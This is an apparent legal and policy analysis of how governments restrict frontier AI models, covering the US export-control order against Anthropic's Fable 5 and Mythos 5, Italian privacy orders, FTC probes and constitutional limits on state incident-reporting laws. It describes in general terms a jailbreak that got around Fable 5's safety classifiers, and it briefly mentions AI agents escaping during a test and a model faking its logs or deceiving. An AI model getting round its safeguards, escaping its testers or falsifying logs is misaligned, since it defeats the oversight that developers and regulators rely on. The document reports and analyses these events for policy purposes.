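On 11 September 2026, a journalist at the Commission's daily press briefing asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to Cornelißen, citing an AFP news report, Regnier added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

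Article 93 requires only that a measure be necessary and appropriate, so "extreme cases" is not a legal condition. The phrase suggests how the Commission intends to use its power, and a provider could quote it in court if the Commission ordered a model withdrawn in a less than extreme case. Cornelißen says it is new for the Commission to publicly link recalls to specific incidents. He considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises developers to build their products so that they can easily switch models.

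His chronology of the EU's actions up to 13 September lists no order. An order by December is also unlikely, since the Commission was still gathering information in November. No evaluation was publicly known, so the Commission had no visible basis for requesting mitigation under Article 93. It could still have restricted or withdrawn a model, or accepted binding commitments from a provider.

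## Restriction orders under laws not written for AI models

The US government forced two AI models offline worldwide three months before the Commission spoke of recalling models. The United States has no equivalent of Article 93, so the Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Italy had earlier restricted two chatbots under data-protection law.

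### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

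Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

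The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*).

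The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

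The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that cloud services do not ask for nationality when users register, and that the order did not stop Americans from forwarding the model's answers to foreigners.

### How a letter can impose a licence requirement

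The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for an export that did not previously need one. The letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. These letters are private and usually concern specific customers.

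Early commentators had to infer the legal basis of the June order, but Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the two models to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

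Lutnick cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia.

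The second provision is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of this provision odd because the order applied to foreigners from every country and the letter named no military-intelligence use. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

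The first provision raises a procedural question. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted other agencies and the public before treating the models as emerging technology, as they believe the act requires. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That does not answer the members' question about how a technology first comes under control.

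### Whether using a model is an export

Export law treats some transfers inside the United States as exports, which lawyers call "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technical drawings to a French engineer in Seattle, the law treats this as an export to France, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule covers the release of technology or source code to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

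Foreign employees at Anthropic who work directly with model weights could well fall under this rule. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the clearest fit for export controls, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Customers send questions to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, but never the weights.

BIS's earlier positions suggest that this is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's briefing on Mondaq cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have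 that power.

The government could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a competitor copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on large numbers of that model's answers. But the regulations do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an expert can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue that an answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This argument works for a functioning exploit but not for a recipe or a cover letter, so it supports controlling some answers rather than the whole model. Rozenshtein says a blanket ban would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

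Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, considered the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate for ordinary users, whose access was the main thing at stake.

### Hearing and court review

Anthropic had no formal hearing before the order, and export law did not entitle it to one. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute that lets companies challenge federal agencies for acting arbitrarily. A company can still argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win. It can also apply for a licence or ask the head of BIS to reconsider, though asking him offered little here because the letter came from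 his superior.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the Commerce Department's order, The Next Web reports. The legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, argued among other things that the department had exceeded its authority under the statute. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

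Fuller review can reveal the evidence behind a government decision, as it did in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026, the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused contract terms on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the record behind its decision to the court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that record as "slim". The government has not published its evidence for the export order.

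### Whether the danger justified the order

Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, is responsible for such assessments. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so a reliable way around them would have been a serious problem.

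Officials had also begun to doubt Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when officials asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence supported it. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

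Unlike the jailbreak, this history would explain why the order included Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need a jailbreak, and why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. This is an inference that the government has not confirmed.

Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, was also unimpressed after reading Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally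 ask. More than 80 security executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Steptoe notes that the government also had supporters, including the Democratic senator Mark Kelly.

On the public evidence, this jailbreak did not justify taking the models away from everyone. The better argument for the order is that one bypass can indicate others, which nobody could rule out in an afternoon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic later blocked the technique, so the request was feasible, but not realistically within 90 minutes.

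### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government knew who would use it. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply it to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A second letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

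By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is right, it weakens the case for the government's order, which made sense only if the old safeguards were inadequate.

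Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and computing power for official testing. It is unclear which of these promises, if any, were conditions for lifting the order. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

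Other developers were affected too. At the White House's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the scheme. Companies are therefore under some pressure to take part, even though the scheme is formally voluntary.

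BIS has since issued a public rule on remote access, but it covers chips rather than models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it on 15 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the requirement depends on how a data centre uses the chips, the rule does not settle whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

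### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, can limit or ban a company's processing of personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A chatbot service cannot run without processing what its users type, so such an order can shut it down.

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In the order, the Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, most of them by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

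On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot which personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The order applied to the companies' own service, and Italians could still run the model on their own machines because DeepSeek had published its weights.

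| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US, 2026) | ChatGPT (Italy, 2023) | DeepSeek (Italy, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reported jailbreak | Data leak, followed by wider privacy objections | Inadequate answer to the regulator |
| Speed | About a day after Amazon's warning | 10 days after the leak | Two days after the first questions |
| Reasons given | Legal provisions only | Published with the order | Published with the order |
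| Route back | Private negotiation | Published list of changes | Compliance with EU data law, without a comparable list |

The Garante also used a law that was not written to keep dangerous models off the market. Its concern was personal data, which data-protection law covers, so OpenAI could see what it had to change. Commerce, by contrast, was worried about a model's hacking abilities, but the law it had applies different rules to people depending on their nationality.

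### The Federal Trade Commission's power to ask questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection and competition law, can also compel information from AI companies. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it does not suspect wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions. If it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct, it can also demand documents and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce it.

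An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

The FTC could demand the logs and staff messages that California's Office of Emergency Services cannot, but its power to act on what it finds is more limited. It could act against a company that deceives customers about its safeguards, but a company whose AI agents escape during an honest test may not have broken any law the FTC enforces. To take a model offline, the FTC also needs a court injunction or an order issued after its own hearing process, rather than just a letter.

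### What a purpose-built procedure would change

A law written for AI models could let officials order a measure suited to the danger. In June 2026, they might have required a stricter filter on security-related requests from Americans and foreigners alike, leaving the model available for other work. Under export control law, they could only require a licence, which in practice made the model unavailable to everyone.

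Such a law could also specify what a company must show to have the restriction on its model lifted. The four House members had to ask Lutnick what his criteria were and who would decide. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for any licensing of frontier models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, warns that one-off decisions can build up into a framework that nobody designed. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Kessler was less supportive and told the committee that more regulation does not mean more national security.

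Giving a provider the 10 working days it normally gets under Article 93 delays a restriction. If Commerce had given Anthropic that period starting on 12 June, it would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax the order. If hostile hackers really had found a way to use Mythos-level abilities, they would have had those two weeks to do so.

A procedure can allow officials to act first and hear the company afterwards, as the EU's does in urgent cases. The Garante restricted ChatGPT without hearing OpenAI, but it published its reasons with the order and followed with its conditions within two weeks. Writing the reasons for an order takes hours, and officials can keep secret evidence in a confidential annex. The technical assessment takes longer under any law. Anthropic and the government needed more than two weeks to resolve a single jailbreak, even with a written report of it. An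 emergency order will therefore often take effect before anyone knows whether it is justified.

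## Constitutional limits on what US states can compel

A developer can argue that the US Constitution forbids the requirements of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The most serious objection to incident reports is that they force a company to speak, and the First Amendment limits when a state can do that. The other objections, from strongest to weakest, are that the law is too vague, takes trade secrets without payment, burdens interstate commerce, and amounts to an unreasonable search.

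No company appears to have challenged either statute in court by early December 2026. The best guidance comes from two suits over other California laws, one on AI training data and one on climate disclosures. Both went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a company's choice to stay silent as well as its choice to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to laws compelling disclosure:

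- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

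The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that they might, because an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding accurate facts about his terms.

The court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is controversial. It said it was not questioning requirements to make factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

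Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019, and that courts later struck down cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disputed the risk. A state that made developers print a warning about AI catastrophes would face the same problem. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid it by leaving the wording to the developer.

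In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws that required companies to write reports. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to explain how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other, challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, required online services to assess the risk that children would see harmful content and plan how to reduce it. The court held that neither kind of report was commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. In *X Corp.* it suggested that a state could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing policies.

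Both laws concerned how companies treat other people's speech, so a state could hope that courts would be more willing to uphold a requirement to report on industrial risks. The Ninth Circuit made that less likely on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

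The judges treated the disclosure of a company's own emissions, including those from the energy it buys, as commercial speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes them comparing these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The figures are facts about the company's operations, and reporting them does not require it to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. This part of SB 253 probably survives intermediate scrutiny.

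The court decided the other way on emissions by suppliers and customers, and on all of SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that risk reports require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and value judgments about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that these duties probably fail it.

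The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, and the judges split 2–1. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, wanted to block all of SB 253. He reasoned that a disclosure does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. A larger panel or the Supreme Court could still take up the case.

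### xAI's suit over training data

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013. That law makes developers publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train AI systems available to Californians. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it.

*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes from Bernal's order, in which he considered the summaries commercial speech because customers could use them to compare models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to influence the views xAI's chatbot expressed, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. He was inclined to think that the disclosures met the *Zauderer* standard, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.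 He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal's. A broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that he expects the state to win, but warned that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI laws go in and out of force unpredictably.

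The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge at a hearing on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited the climate ruling and another recent decision that upheld a disclosure law on drug prices. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the judges had not published a decision by 28 November.

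### Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each contain several duties to disclose, and a court could uphold some while striking down others.

| Duty | Closest precedent | Risk of strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Existing company policies (*X Corp.*) | Low to moderate |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments | Climate-risk reports (*Sanchez*) | High |
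| File a confidential incident report | A company's own emissions (*Sanchez*) | Moderate, because the public never sees the report |

A safety framework mostly describes what a company does, such as how it tests its models and protects their weights. Customers who build products on a model have an obvious interest in this, and the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. But both statutes require a company to write a framework covering listed topics, even if it has no such policy. The topic most open to constitutional challenge is the threshold at which the developer considers a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, since choosing a threshold takes judgment.

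Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. This requirement closely resembles SB 261, because the developer has to judge what might happen, using the legislature's definition of catastrophic risk. California could reply that SB 53 requires only a summary of work the company has already done by its own methods. That reply is good for test results, because "the model failed to guide a novice through these laboratory steps" reports a past event, whereas "the model is unlikely to cause mass casualties" is a prediction. A court might therefore protect statements of test results less than predictions.

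If strict scrutiny applied, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would find it harder to show that the law was narrowly tailored. In *Sanchez* the court said that California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly. For AI, California could partly answer the first point with its legislature's finding that voluntary disclosure by developers was uneven. The industry may not welcome the second, because it would steer legislators away from disclosure requirements and towards rules on how companies build and run their models.

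The requirement to submit confidential summaries of risk from internal use is also vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the summaries contain the same sort of judgment as the published assessments. Their confidentiality may not protect the requirement. The assessments in *NetChoice* were also confidential, and the Ninth Circuit saw no reason why this made the First Amendment inapplicable. It relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially disclose their major donors to the attorney general.

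A requirement to report incidents is easier to defend because the reports are mostly factual. But the company must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which means applying the state's label to its own conduct. For an incident of deception, it has to say that the model showed increased catastrophic risk. The states could reduce this problem by accepting reports that give the facts and leave the classification to officials.

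Whether a report that only officials read counts as commercial speech is a harder question. Bernal's reasoning relied on customers comparing models, and the *Sanchez* majority relied on investors deciding what to invest in. A confidential incident report helps neither group. A developer could therefore argue that the report is ordinary compelled speech, subject to strict scrutiny, and that confidentiality has weakened the state's case.

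The states can reasonably answer that governments routinely collect facts from businesses for their own use, from tax returns to reports of workplace deaths, and that courts do not usually treat this as a threat to free expression. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar objection from an investment firm that had to report its holdings to the securities regulator. The court stressed that the firm's only audience was the regulator, not the public. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow that decision, and *NetChoice* supports the objection, but it concerned opinions about harmful content rather than an account of an accident.

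The duty to report incidents has a fair chance of surviving even strict scrutiny, because it requires a short statement about an event that has usually already injured someone. SB 53 defines these incidents so narrowly that, in the state's view, the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law. The narrow definition makes the duty less useful for warning but easier to justify in court. If New York's office used its rulemaking power to require reports of near misses, it would get more information but have a weaker constitutional defence.

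A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably start in New York, where Ninth Circuit rulings are not binding. The Second Circuit, which hears appeals there, has interpreted *Zauderer* more broadly. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it applied the lenient test to a Vermont law requiring labels on light bulbs that contain mercury, although the law was not aimed at deceptive advertising. New York's public disclosure requirements may therefore be safer than California's identical ones. The decision gives less support to requirements for confidential reports, because it too involved informing consumers.

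If a court struck down a state's risk-assessment duty, the state could still keep its incident-reporting duty. The court would have to decide whether the legislature would have wanted incident reporting without risk assessments. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit sent that kind of question back to the trial court even though SB 253 says that its parts can stand separately. The question should be easier for SB 53, because its incident-reporting duty has its own section and works without a published risk assessment.

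### Vagueness

Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, a law that penalises people must give them fair notice of what it requires. Courts apply this rule less strictly to civil penalties than to criminal ones.

xAI argued that AB 2013 failed this test because the statute did not define "dataset" or "high-level summary". Bernal was unimpressed. A list of required topics followed the second phrase, and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

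Most of the definition of a critical safety incident is clearer than that. A developer can tell whether a person has died or been injured, though it may struggle to show that a model was the cause. The clause on deception is less clear, because informed people can disagree about whether behaviour like that of the Hugging Face agents demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The states can reply that "material" is a familiar legal word and that frontier developers know more than anyone about what their models might do. New York can also clarify the term by rule. A court would be unlikely to strike down the whole duty just because one clause is hard to apply in close cases. Vagueness is a more promising defence for a company penalised for not reporting a borderline case that it had judged in good faith. The statutes protect reasonable, good-faith statements, but that protection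 might not help this company, because it made no statement.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation, and this rule also binds the states. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, so a state that publishes it may destroy its value.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the federal Environmental Protection Agency data on the safety of its pesticides. Whether disclosure took Monsanto's property depended on whether the company could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality for information that a company marked as a trade secret, so disclosing that information could be a taking. Monsanto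 could not object to the disclosure of data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew then that the agency might disclose the data.

Warning companies in advance that a state may publish their information does not always make publication constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could benefit public health. The lead opinion rejected the argument that the companies had accepted publication by choosing to sell in the state, since they received nothing in return beyond permission to carry on a lawful business.

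Developers could make the same argument about anything SB 53 or the RAISE Act forced them to publish. Both statutes largely avoid it by letting developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. AB 2013 has no comparable clause, but xAI still failed to win an injunction on this ground. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* says this was because xAI did not identify its secrets specifically enough.

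Incident reports pose little danger to trade secrets because they are short and exempt from public-records requests. A developer can usually report that a model faked its logs without revealing how it trained the model. Under *Monsanto*, the exemption also gives the developer a reasonable expectation of secrecy, which strengthens its position if officials later publish the report. Trade secrets in a report normally keep their protection when officials share it within government.

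New York's summaries of internal risk are less secure because of the drafting error in the exemption meant to protect them. If a court read the exemption literally, the office might have to release summaries containing valuable technical details, and developers could then rely on *Reilly*. The legislature could fix this by correcting the error.

### Commerce between states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

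Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and outside businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, which would have forced the grower to build a packing plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the state's interest in having its name on the boxes did not justify that burden.

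*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever they were raised, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is generally invalid because it has large practical effects elsewhere. By five votes to four, it also upheld the dismissal of the producers' *Pike* claim, but the majority did not agree on why. Some justices thought courts could not weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs, while others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate trade.

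A frontier developer usually trains one model and serves it to the whole country, perhaps from data centres in several states. If California dictated how the model must behave, it could in practice determine the model's design nationwide. xAI made a similar argument against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, reports that the company objected to Colorado regulating work done entirely outside the state and pointed out that it has no offices in Colorado.

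A company can report to the state without changing its model. It must notify two offices under different deadlines, but it can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. If California could require out-of-state farmers to rebuild their barns to sell there, a few hours of a compliance officer's time are unlikely to be a clearly excessive burden. More states might add their own forms, but filing several similar forms would still be a small burden for a company with revenue above $500 million.

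In the climate case, business groups also claimed an undue burden on interstate commerce. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed that claim in February 2025, and its August *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the suit as only a First Amendment challenge.

A developer would have a better argument if a state regulated an event that had no connection to it. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that required royalties on art sales made wholly in other states. The RAISE Act guards against this problem by requiring a link to New York. SB 53 has no such clause, but the leading developers are based in California or sell there, and a court could read the statute to require some link to the state.

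New York's law will fall mostly on companies from elsewhere because few frontier developers are based there, but that alone is not discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations although every producer affected came from outside the state. The RAISE Act's exemption for academic research is harder to defend if it favours accredited universities in New York over those elsewhere. But universities do not normally train models at frontier scale, and a court could remove the unequal treatment without changing companies' duty to report.

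### Searches and demands for records

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court applied it to a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. A hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court held that hotels must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they face a penalty for refusing it. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers.

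Incident reports do not raise this problem, because the developer writes them and officials do not inspect its records. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that required banks to report large cash transactions, though that information was much more routine than what an incident report contains. A company also cannot refuse to report on the ground that the facts might incriminate it, because the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination does not protect corporations.

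The objection would be stronger if a state demanded the underlying evidence. In 2019 a federal judge in New York suspended a city law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on nearly all their local listings every month. He found that the law probably violated the Fourth Amendment because it collected private business records in bulk, without suspicion about particular hosts. A rule requiring frontier developers to send all their agents' logs to New York's office could fail for the same reason.

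A few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, are exceptions, and businesses in them expect routine inspections. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court refused to extend the exception to hotels, although cities had regulated them for centuries. The frontier AI industry had almost no specific regulation before 2025, so it would be a poor candidate.

A state can avoid most of these problems by using a subpoena, a demand that the recipient can challenge before a judge. The demand must be relevant to a lawful inquiry, reasonably limited in scope and specific about what it seeks. After an incident, a request for one model's logs over the relevant week should meet that standard. If New York's office writes a rule requiring evidence after an incident, the rule could let developers challenge a demand in court before penalties begin.

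## Federal preemption of state AI reporting laws

No federal law had preempted SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Congress had not passed a statute on frontier AI, no court was known to have held that federal law preempts either act, and the Justice Department had not publicly sued over them.

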